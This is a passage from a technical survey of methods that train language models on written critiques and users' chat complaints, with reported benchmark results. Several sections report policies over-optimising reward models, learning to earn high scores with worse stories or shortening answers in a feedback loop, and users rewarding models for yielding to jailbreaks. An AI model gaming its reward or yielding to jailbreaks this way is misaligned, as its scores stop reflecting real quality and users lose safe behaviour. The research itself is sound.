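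RM-NLHF and EnGRICH use critiques in addition to preference labels, not in place of them. Every pair in their training data has a label, and if the reward model's verdict disagrees with it, the critique gets no reward. The results show that labels with written reasons can train a reward model better than labels alone, at least when paid annotators write the reasons.

One RM-NLHF experiment relied less on labels. The researchers used only MetaRM's predictions for the half of HelpSteer3 whose critiques they had set aside, ignoring whether the verdict matched the label. MetaRM had still learned to predict a reward that depended on labels. Compared with the standard method, average accuracy was slightly higher on a Qwen model (0.558 versus 0.555) but lower on a Llama model (0.614 versus 0.636), where accuracy on one benchmark fell from 0.52 to 0.36.

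Found critiques usually discuss only one item, which is a serious obstacle to using them with RM-NLHF. A referee reviewing a paper, for example, doesn't say which other papers it is better than. A developer who wanted to use RM-NLHF on referees' reports would first have to pair up papers and decide which of each pair was better, perhaps from the referees' scores. Differences between referees' standards would then affect which paper was judged better.

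### Turning feedback into yes-or-no principles

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, come closer to replacing comparisons. They point out that people who review restaurants or products online rarely compare two explicitly, so their reward model judges single answers. It receives a request, an answer and a principle such as "accuracy of information", and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

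The principles come from HelpSteer3's longer written feedback. For each piece of feedback, the language model DeepSeek V3 listed the principles mentioned, whether the answer met each one, and a supporting quotation. For example, an annotator wrote that some code needed comments where it had changed, which became "includes inline comments: no". The researchers rejected a principle if its quotation didn't resemble anything in the feedback, and dropped those that the answer only partly met. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar. This cut about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of them, and the majority agreed with the extraction 89% of the time.

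The researchers directly compared this model, which was trained on written feedback, with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers. The written-feedback model was more accurate on RM-Bench (83.6% vs. 78.5%), which tests whether a reward model can spot small errors and ignore style, and on JudgeBench (76.3% vs. 68.9%), which tests whether it can recognise correct answers.

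The margin depends on two choices, though. For each part of a benchmark, the researchers gave their model the principle that best described what that part measured, but the Bradley–Terry model could not take a principle as input. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, their model's scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%, which reduced its lead. They also trained the Bradley–Terry model on all of HelpSteer3-Preference, although NVIDIA had got better results from parts of it. NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, but no single model achieved both scores.

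Training a Qwen3-32B policy with the generative version of RLBFF's principle-based reward model raised its Arena-Hard v2 score from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5. The generative model may have done better partly because it can reason before judging.

The extraction discards most of what makes a critique specific. More than half of the principles are a single word, such as "clarity", and a critique of up to 250 words yields only 1.27 principles on average. The reward model doesn't learn which sentence was unclear or how much it mattered. Requiring annotators to agree also removes objections that only one careful reader noticed. Wang and colleagues accepted these losses to avoid training on mistaken principles, and when they relaxed the agreement rule, the reward model got worse. Most naturally occurring critiques couldn't pass such a filter, because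 it needs several critics of the same item.

### Written feedback under optimisation pressure

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show how well a reward model will work once a policy starts to exploit it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this with short stories. The policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote stories of about 1,000 words. An "expert" judged a story by writing a detailed critique and giving it a score out of 100. Having the expert judge every story during training would be too expensive, so the researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate the expert's judgements and used the copy as the reward model. Every few hundred steps, they collected new expert judgements of the policy's latest stories and updated the reward model.

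They compared two versions trained on the same number of stories. One learned to write the expert's whole assessment, including the critique, the deliberation over the score, and the score. The other learned to predict only the score.

The version of the reward model trained on full assessments withstood 800 steps of optimisation between updates. It eventually improved the policy's stories by 39 points, as much as training directly on the expert's scores did. The policy over-optimised against the version trained on scores within 200 steps of every update. Each update brought that version back into agreement with the expert, but the policy soon learned new ways to get high scores with worse stories.

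Ye and Benton also tested critiques without scores. They showed the reward model the expert's critique of a story, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce that assessment without seeing the critique. With a smaller supply of stories, this recovered about 80% of the possible gain, the same as giving it both critiques and scores, so the scores seemed to add nothing to the critiques.

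This is the strongest sign so far that written criticism can make a reward model harder to exploit, but the expert was an AI, Claude Opus 4.1. Its instructions described its taste, including a dislike of clichés and overt philosophising. Claude also judged the final quality, so the result shows that the policy learned to write what Claude rates highly, not what human readers would. The weaker reward model learned from scores, so the experiment doesn't compare critiques with preference comparisons. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

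The two reward models also differed in form. The one trained on full assessments was generative and could reason about a story before scoring it, while the one trained on scores used a separate output layer to produce a number directly. This difference alone can affect performance. When NVIDIA trained both kinds on HelpSteer3's preference labels, the generative model scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and the scalar one 78.5%, though they started from different base models. A fairer test would let a generative model write freely about each story and reward it only for matching the expert's score. If that model was still over-optimised quickly, the critiques would explain the advantage of the model trained on full assessments.

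Training the reward model required a large number of critiques. Training on a small number of the expert's assessments made the model agree with the expert less than before, and the smallest successful run started with 3,000. Putting critiques in the model's prompt instead required fewer, but recovered at most about 35% of the possible gain.

An archive could easily supply thousands of critiques, but they wouldn't be about the policy's own stories. In a further test, Ye and Benton retrained the policy from scratch against reward models saved at different stages. A reward model trained only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories couldn't recover the full gain, but those also trained on critiques of its later stories could, probably because they had learned to recognise the tricks that the policy picks up during training. Archived critiques of other people's fiction wouldn't cover those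 tricks, so a developer who starts with an archive would probably still need someone to criticise the policy's stories as it changes.

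## Training a model directly on critiques, without a separate reward model

RM-NLHF and similar methods use critiques to train a reward model, then use that model to train the policy. A developer can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the critiques.

An example from *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates every method below. A model is asked to write a function that adds up every other number in a list, starting with the first, so 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 4. It writes `return sum(lst)`, which adds up the whole list and gives 10. A human critic points out that the program sums every element and advises slicing the list in steps of two before summing. The corrected line is `return sum(lst[::2])`.

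### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced the method that they later named imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF:

1. A model writes an answer.
2. A person criticises it.
3. A model reads the task, the answer and the critique, and writes several refinements.
4. A scoring step keeps the refinement that best follows the critique.
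5. The developer fine-tunes the policy to produce that refinement from the task alone.

In the example, the policy learns to write `sum(lst[::2])` when it sees the task, with no critique in its prompt.

For the first experiment, the researchers wrote 100 critiques of summaries of Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred summaries from the GPT-3 model trained using these critiques to the Reddit users' own summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the first drafts of the summaries. With only 100 test posts, that difference could be due to chance.

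In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 5,000 critiques from paid annotators. Each critique had to address the summary's most important shortcoming. The same annotator also compared two other summaries of the same post and wrote an ideal summary.

The ILF model's summaries beat the annotators' ideal ones 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the ideal summaries themselves and 22.5% for an instruction-tuned GPT-3 without further training. These figures are lower than the 51% from 2022 partly because the summaries used for comparison were better. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time.

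Scheurer and colleagues also trained a reward model on the 5,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned GPT-3. This beat ILF alone. Picking the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model worked better still and matched the annotators, with a win rate of 50.8%, although that figure comes from a separate evaluation. They conclude that models learn different things from critiques and comparisons.

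The test gave comparisons an advantage, because the reward model could choose among 64 summaries while the ILF model wrote only one. But annotators spent more time on the critiques, taking about 183 seconds to write one and 62 seconds to make a comparison. In the time it took to write 5,000 critiques, they could have made about 15,000 comparisons.

The critiques also account for only part of the refinements' improvement. When a model rewrote its summary without seeing any critique, evaluators preferred the new version 59% of the time. With a critique, the figure was 64%, and choosing the best of five refinements raised it to 69%. A language model made that choice after being asked whether each refinement incorporated the feedback, and its picks beat random ones 56% of the time. Picking the longest refinement beat random choice 65% of the time, perhaps because most of the critiques concerned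 how much of the post the summary covered.

Refinements of programs can be filtered better because programs can be tested. In work first reported in a 2023 preprint, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen and colleagues kept a refinement only if it passed the task's unit tests. Their six-billion-parameter code model solved 26% of test problems on its first try before training and 36% afterwards. Fine-tuning on corrections written by people gave 33%, and fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions gave 22%.

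This took just 122 human critiques. Of these, 44 helped train a second model to write refinements, and 78 led to refinements that passed the tests. Critiques of another 50 programs led to no refinements that passed. When a version of GPT-3.5 wrote both the critiques and the refinements, the policy solved at most 25% of problems. That comparison changes the refiner as well as the critic, and both models are long out of date. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and AI critiques to narrow.

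### The reward inside the policy

ILF has no reward model that learns from critiques, but Scheurer and colleagues show that it can be read as Bayesian inference about which answers are good:

P(answer | it is good) ∝ P(answer) × P(it is good | answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(answer) is the starting model's probability of writing the answer, and the last term grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model toward a distribution of the same form, with the starting model's probabilities multiplied by e^(r/τ).

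If the starting model writes a correct program 5% of the time, reinforcement learning needs about twenty attempts to find one to reward. With the critique in its prompt, a capable model may write a correct program almost every time. Fine-tuning on that program then makes the model more likely to write it without the critique. The trained policy favours high-reward answers, so in a sense it has learned the reward, but only as a change in its own probabilities.

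Refinements written in response to critiques aren't a fair sample of good answers, so the derivation should weight each one to correct for this. Scheurer and colleagues can't calculate the weights, so they assume the feedback is good enough that they can ignore the weights. The assumption would fail for the editor who complains about grammar out of habit. Most refinements would fix grammar, and the policy would learn to write grammatical stories with weak plots.

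### Text2Grad: rewards for parts of an answer

*Text2Grad* still uses a separate reward model, but one that marks up an answer instead of giving it a single score. GPT-4o first criticises sample answers and quotes their good and poor passages. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model then learns to do the same for new answers. During training, it marks up whatever the policy writes, and each token receives a reward δ:

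- +1 if the token is in a good passage,
- −1 if it is in a poor passage, and
- 0 otherwise.

The policy's parameters then move in the direction

sum over tokens of δ × ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where ∇ log π is the change in parameters that most increases the token's probability. Good passages become more likely and poor ones less likely. In practice, Text2Grad feeds these rewards into PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, along with a KL penalty.

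For the flawed program, the reward model might mark the line that defines the function as good and `sum(lst)` as poor. A single low score for the whole program would have discouraged both. But the correct expression also begins with `sum(lst`. The first mistake is the closing bracket, which appears where `[::2]` should be, so penalising the whole expression discourages some code that the policy should keep.

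When a critique points out an omission, there is usually no passage to mark. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's critique is that a summary leaves out a worry about a manuscript being rejected, and the passages marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Making those phrases less likely may free up space, but it gives the policy no signal about what to add. This matters for the Reddit summaries because 77% of the annotators' critiques concerned coverage.

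Text2Grad nevertheless did better than PPO with a single score on all three kinds of task. The table shows the overlap between summaries and human-written ones (ROUGE-L), the average share of programming problems solved, and how often an LLM judge preferred the policy's answers to a reference model's (AlpacaEval). GPT-4o wrote the critiques used for both Text2Grad rows.

| Training method | Summaries | Programs | General questions |
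|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a single score | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| Text2Grad, passages marked without written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

When GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining its judgement, Text2Grad fell behind PPO on two of the three tasks. The written reasoning seems to have led to better marks.

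The researchers also tried human critiques of the summaries. The policy scored 0.286 on overlap with a reference summary, slightly below the 0.291 it reached with GPT-4o's critiques and well above PPO. This is one of the few direct comparisons of human and AI critiques, but it covers only one task, and overlap is a crude measure of quality.

The reward model was much better at finding faulty passages in code than in prose. GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor in programs. For general questions, the figure was 46%, and the reward model missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked.

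### Feedback-conditional policies: writing to earn a comment

Luo and colleagues train a feedback-conditional policy: from a prompt containing a task and a comment, it learns to write the answer that received that comment. In the example, the training prompt contains the task and the critic's complaint, and the target is the flawed `return sum(lst)`. Other training examples pair praise with good answers. After training, the prompt includes the praise that the answer should earn, such as "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion."

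With enough data, the policy approaches

π(answer | task, comment) ∝ π_start(answer | task) × P(comment | task, answer)

where π_start is the starting model and the last term is the chance that the critic would make this comment about this answer. Suppose the starting model writes the flawed program 60% of the time, the correct one 20%, and other wrong programs 20%. The critic would praise the correct program 90% of the time and any wrong one 5%. Multiplying gives 0.18 for the correct program, 0.03 for the flawed one and 0.01 for the rest. Asking for praise therefore raises the chance of the correct program from 20% to 82%.

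The method can learn from bad answers without imitating them by default, but it makes poor use of suggested fixes. The advice to slice the list is paired with a program that doesn't slice it, so the policy can benefit only indirectly, by connecting the advice with what it has learned from other programs and comments.

In a second stage, the policy generates answers with praise as the target feedback, receives new critiques of those answers, and trains on the answers paired with the new critiques. If the target was "correct and clear" but the policy generated the flawed program again, it learns to associate that program with a complaint.

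Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as the critic throughout. Training on its written critiques raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. Training on numerical scores from the same critic worked about as well on these tasks, reaching 38.4% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that favours answers scoring above the average for their prompt.

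The trained policy solved 68.5% of MATH-500 problems when the prompt contained praise, but only 17.1% when it contained a comment calling the answer incoherent and incomplete. GPT-5-nano also wrote critiques in the style of ordinary users. In a smaller training run, these gave an average score of 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for critiques in the style of professional reviewers. Even vague comments were therefore useful, though a model imitating users probably makes fewer mistakes than users do.

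The method still used numbers, although the paper's title describes learning "without scalar rewards". The researchers selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the first stage, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

Runaway training is still possible without a reward model. When some of the praise mentioned conciseness, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and shortened its answers further. Luo and colleagues had to filter out comments about length.

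### Reinforcement learning from text feedback: doing without the critique later

A policy that improves its answer after reading a critique is of limited use when nobody is there to write one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a policy on pairs of attempts separated by a critique, but measure success only by the first attempt. They use two methods to carry the benefit of critiques over to that first attempt.

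In **self-distillation**, the policy learns to write its second attempt the first time. The update is

(reward of second attempt − average reward of first attempts) × ∇ log π(second attempt | original task)

The policy generates the second attempt with the critique in its prompt, but the update changes the probability of generating that attempt from the task alone. Suppose a quarter of its first attempts at the summing task were right. A corrected program has a reward of 1, so the multiplier is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and `sum(lst[::2])` becomes more likely as a first attempt. A failed second attempt has a reward of 0, so its multiplier is −0.25 and it becomes less likely.

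Reinforcement learning more commonly subtracts the average reward of the second attempts. But if the critique were so helpful that every second attempt succeeded, the multiplier would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from it.

**Feedback modelling** adds the loss −log π(critique | task, answer) to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the policy also learns to predict the critique. Given the flawed program, it learns to predict a complaint about summing every element. Because the same parameters are used to write programs, learning to recognise a fault may help the policy avoid it, although the added loss doesn't directly teach it to write a better program. The trained policy can also criticise and revise its own answers, though the gains level off after a few rounds.

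The table shows first-attempt results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote the critiques. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, and Binary Matrix is a grid puzzle. An LLM judge scored the stories from 1 to 10.

| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
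| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Stories (LitBench) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Merely showing the policy critiques during training did little to improve its first attempts, except on Binary Matrix. The content of the critiques also mattered, since self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But the critic is nearly thirty times the policy's size and can probably solve many of the puzzles itself, so some of the gain may come from the critic passing on its solutions.

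In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit when they tested feedback modelling on a Qwen model trained on 4,000 maths problems. Feedback modelling averaged 39.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that trains the policy to match, without seeing the critique, the token probabilities it would produce after reading the critique. It averaged 38.8% in the same test. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune these two. Song and colleagues' gains were also much smaller in maths than on puzzles.

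Li and colleagues' method, MulFeRL, averaged 46.3%. It obtains a critique only when every attempt at a problem has failed, and updates the policy only if an automatic checker confirms that a later attempt succeeded. MulFeRL and both of Song and colleagues' methods therefore need a task reward as well as critiques, which help the policy find answers that earn the reward.

### What a separate reward model adds

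A reward model can score answers that nobody has criticised. Scheurer and colleagues used one to pick the best of 64 summaries, which raised the win rate far more than ILF did alone.

A feedback-conditional policy contains a score of this kind. Rearranging its formula gives

log π(answer | task, praise) − log π_start(answer | task) = log P(praise | task, answer) − log P(praise | task)

The left side compares the trained policy's probability of writing the answer, when conditioned on praise, with the starting model's. The first term on the right is the log probability that the critic would praise the answer. Luo and colleagues prove that the ideal policy maximises this term minus a KL penalty, so the term acts as a reward. The last term is the same for every answer to a task, so the left side, like a Bradley–Terry score, can only compare answers to the same task. This score is exact only if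 the policy has learned the formula perfectly, and it changes with the wording of the praise.

A separate reward model is also easier to audit, because a developer can freeze it and test it on answers with known faults before any policy trains against it. Text2Grad keeps this advantage, and its marked passages show what each update will encourage. With feedback modelling, a developer can prompt the policy to criticise an answer, but the same parameters produce both the answers and the critiques. A policy that misinterprets "every other number" as starting with the second might generate a faulty program and then a critique approving it.

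The third loss is protection against bad critiques. Suppose the critic had wrongly advised starting from the second number. The methods would respond differently:

- **ILF** would discard the resulting program because it fails the unit tests. For summaries, ILF has no such check. Its filter asks whether a refinement follows the critique, so it would favour the one that most faithfully repeats the critic's mistake.
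- **Text2Grad** would be fairly safe from a single mistake, because its reward model learns from thousands of critiques. It would still learn a mistake that critics often make.
- **A feedback-conditional policy** would learn what this critic says, right or wrong. If the critic regularly praised programs that start from the second number, asking for praise would produce more of them.
- **Self-distillation** would make the faulty revision less likely, because it earns no reward. Feedback modelling would still train the policy to predict the bad advice.

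*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), however, an agent playing a simple grid game still learned well when 30% of the comments on its moves were wrong. But those comments only told it to keep or change a move, and the researchers chose at random which ones would be wrong, so the test didn't cover a critic's habitual errors.

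Unit tests and answer keys catch both kinds of error, but they exist mainly for code and maths. With ILF or a feedback-conditional policy, an editor's bad advice about a story would go unchecked unless the developer had another way to judge stories, such as a reward model trained on many readers' opinions.

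## What users' complaints in conversation teach a model

Most training results so far come from elicited or AI-written critiques. Users' complaints to chatbots occur naturally and are logged with the request and the answer, so they allow a more direct test of whether naturally occurring critiques produce better models.

### How often users react

In their 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted users' reactions into five kinds. To find these reactions, they read 223 English conversations in which the user wrote at least twice, all from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models.

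| Reaction | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and helps to correct it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Only points out an error | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These 101 reactions came from 77 conversations, about a third of those the researchers read, which the paper rounds to 30%. Two-thirds of the million conversations contain only one user message and so can't include a reaction, which means the share across the whole collection is probably nearer 12%. Users tell the model it is wrong in only 31 of the reactions, and they say anything about the fault or the fix in only 18 of those.

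Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first and found feedback in more than half of them. Most of the conversations were already known to contain feedback. But they also drew 34 at random from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, and in 30 of these the user's second message contained feedback. The rate seems to depend heavily on what people use the chatbot for and on where annotators draw the line between a complaint and a follow-up question.

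*WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on WildChat users' follow-up messages, found that only 1% of 10,000 follow-ups were positive. Silence can't be treated as praise or blame, because some answers are much more likely than others to draw a reaction, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out.

### Extracting the feedback and training on it

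To find feedback in the whole LMSYS collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the language model Mixtral the five definitions and asked it to quote each reaction and name its kind. A script discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages. On the conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, Mixtral flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real reactions.

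Some of the errors were debatable. After a model had described how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral counted this as a request for clarification, while the annotator considered it a new question. But the prompt had to include the definitions. When it asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the annotator's.

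The full run produced 173,859 reactions, about fifteen negative for every positive. In the main training experiment, however, the researchers used only positive reactions, fine-tuning three models on about 8,400 answers that users had liked. A human annotator preferred the fine-tuned Mistral-7B to the original in 77% of comparisons.

The original Mistral-7B had no training as an assistant, so training on almost any conversations might have helped. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on praised answers to the original 78% of the time, and it preferred a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats to the original 75% of the time, so most of the gain had little to do with feedback.

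Adding complaints raised the 78% figure to 79%, and scores from two reward models used as judges rose by three and four points. The training method, KTO, uses single answers labelled good or bad, and each complaint served only as a "bad" label. The model therefore learned which answers to avoid but not what users had said about them.

The labels taken from users' feedback can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that LMSYS users' praise tended to follow poorer and slightly more toxic requests, and that some users praised a model for giving in to a jailbreak, an attempt to get round its safety training. *WildReward* describes users who complain about a correct refusal. Both groups of users reward a model for giving way, as annotators do when they favour answers that agree with them. Complaints about refusals may be uncommon, since Liu and colleagues classed fewer than 3% of answers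 as refusals.

### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the words of a complaint are useful. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, they had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements. It wrote one by using the complaint to improve the original answer, and the other from the user's request alone.

A reward model then compared the two. It preferred the rewrite in 48% of cases on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat when its input included the complaint, but in only 19% and 9% when its input included just the original request. GPT-4o-mini was apparently following the complaints, but its answers were no better, even when judged against those complaints.

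However, the rewrites were at a disadvantage. Unlike the fresh answers, they started from a weaker model's answer, which on LMSYS was most often Vicuna-13B's, and may have kept some of its faults.

The researchers also fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 answers of each kind. GPT-4 scored the models' answers on MT-Bench, which contains 80 short questions, and WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users.

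| Model and training conversations | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, rewrites | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on rewrites helped more than training on fresh answers in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons, but less in all four WildBench comparisons. Training on the rewrites lowered Vicuna-7B's WildBench score from its initial 26.0. Mistral-7B started at −19.0 and improved greatly with either kind of answer.

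Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

### LLM judges that miss corrections

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints improve answers but that automatic judges don't detect the improvement. They had a model revise the same faulty answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without, so that neither revision had the advantage of starting from scratch.

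The researchers first planted errors, so they knew the right fix for each one. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts is missing the condition that limits it to those accounts, so it would delete every account. A language model wrote short complaints in the style of a hurried user. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the planted errors without a complaint and 95.6% with a complaint that gave the fix. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 49.2% to 80.8%.

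Vaguer complaints helped less. In a smaller test, complaints that named the problem without giving a fix added about 6 percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen, while those that only called the answer wrong added 3 and 10.

The researchers then used 1,000 pieces of real feedback. Gemini fixed 89% of the issues when it had access to the user's words, up from 70% without them, and Qwen fixed 53%, up from 26%. But a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, more often preferred the revisions written without the feedback when it compared each pair without seeing the feedback itself, by 55% to 33% for Gemini's revisions and 52% to 35% for Qwen's.

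That preference isn't always a mistake, because both revisions may have fixed the issue. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the issue. The judge chose that revision in 34% of 215 cases for Gemini and 54% of 274 cases for Qwen.

Style seems to be part of the reason. Revisions made without feedback more often changed tone, length or formatting, while those made with feedback more often changed the content. A judge may also overlook an error that it couldn't have found itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's repairs of planted errors, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if Gemini had fixed the same error without seeing the complaint, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed the complaint.

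The 34% figure is less reliable than it looks. Nobody had planted the errors in the real conversations, so a language model decided whether each revision had dealt with the user's message. Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between its decisions and a human annotator's was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. In some of the 215 cases, the judge may have been right to prefer the other revision. The measure also favours revisions made with feedback, because their writer had already read the message used to mark them.

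The planted errors give firmer evidence. On these, the judge chose the repaired answer 81% of the time for Qwen but only 55% for Gemini. LLM judges clearly miss some corrections, especially to errors that a strong model overlooks, but it is uncertain how often this happens in real conversations. Human judges couldn't easily resolve this, because the annotators found it very hard to compare such long and technical answers.

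This explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. Their reward model still didn't score the rewrites higher, even when given the complaint. The losses on WildBench could be due to a judge that misses corrections on hard questions, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models in their 2026 study, so they can't show that a better judge would reverse the result.

The two studies also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash discard feedback that wouldn't improve the answer for other people asking the same question, and it kept only 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of 165 decisions. The filter was meant to remove cases like one where a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Training on a rewrite of that recipe would teach a model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Liu and colleagues had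 no such filter, which could help explain why their models did worse on clearly stated requests.

### Learning from the change in token probabilities

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the content of a complaint without rewriting the answer. They apply to real conversations a form of self-distillation that other researchers had tested on tasks such as maths. The method works as follows:

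1. The policy reads the conversation up to the request and calculates how probable it finds each token of the logged answer.
2. It calculates these probabilities again with the user's next message added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use that message as a guide.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the user's message raised its probability, and less likely if the message lowered it.

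The training signal for each token is

log π(token | conversation, user's next message, earlier tokens) − log π(token | conversation, earlier tokens)

In their example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
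|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

With these numbers, most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer first goes beyond what the user asked for. After the comma, "water" is a natural continuation with or without the complaint. Making the comma less likely makes the policy more likely to stop after "YES", which is what the user wanted.

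The signal is also close to zero when the next message has nothing to do with the answer. If a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks for 27 × 4, the second request barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email. If the user instead asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" receive large penalties.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the signal summed over an answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the policy treats the user's message as evidence about the answer, following Bayes' rule. A policy that did this would make the faulty answer more probable, because a complaint about extra words is most likely after an answer that contains them. In practice, the instruction to use the message as a guide makes the faulty answer less probable. The derivation therefore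 supports the method only weakly, and the experiments matter more.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from the approximately 3% of the collection that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They repeated the training with 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
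| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every benchmark when the conversations contain a lot of feedback. IFEval and MMLU-Pro don't use an LLM judge. In IFEval, programs check whether responses follow the instructions, and MMLU-Pro scores answers against a key. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models improved only slightly.

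Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged answers, many of which came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the models weren't simply copying those answers. A control that paired each answer with a reply from another conversation would show more directly how much of the improvement came from what users said.

### Corrections for everyone and preferences of one user

The log-ratio doesn't distinguish a mistake from a personal preference, which is an advantage when adapting a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a separately trained copy of Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model soon adapted. The researchers warn that a real user could steer a model towards unsafe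 behaviour in the same way.

A model that serves everyone has to separate the two. In August 2026, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, proposed doing this within a single message. Suppose the user who asked for a pasta recipe replies, "You never said how long to boil it. Can it be vegan? Also, write me a poem about Rome." Their system, SLIFT, splits the message into separate points and gives each one a label:

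- **Fix** if every fully correct answer to the original request would have to include it, such as the boiling time
- **Spec** if it suits the request but a correct answer could leave it out, such as making the dish vegan
- **Null** if it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as the poem

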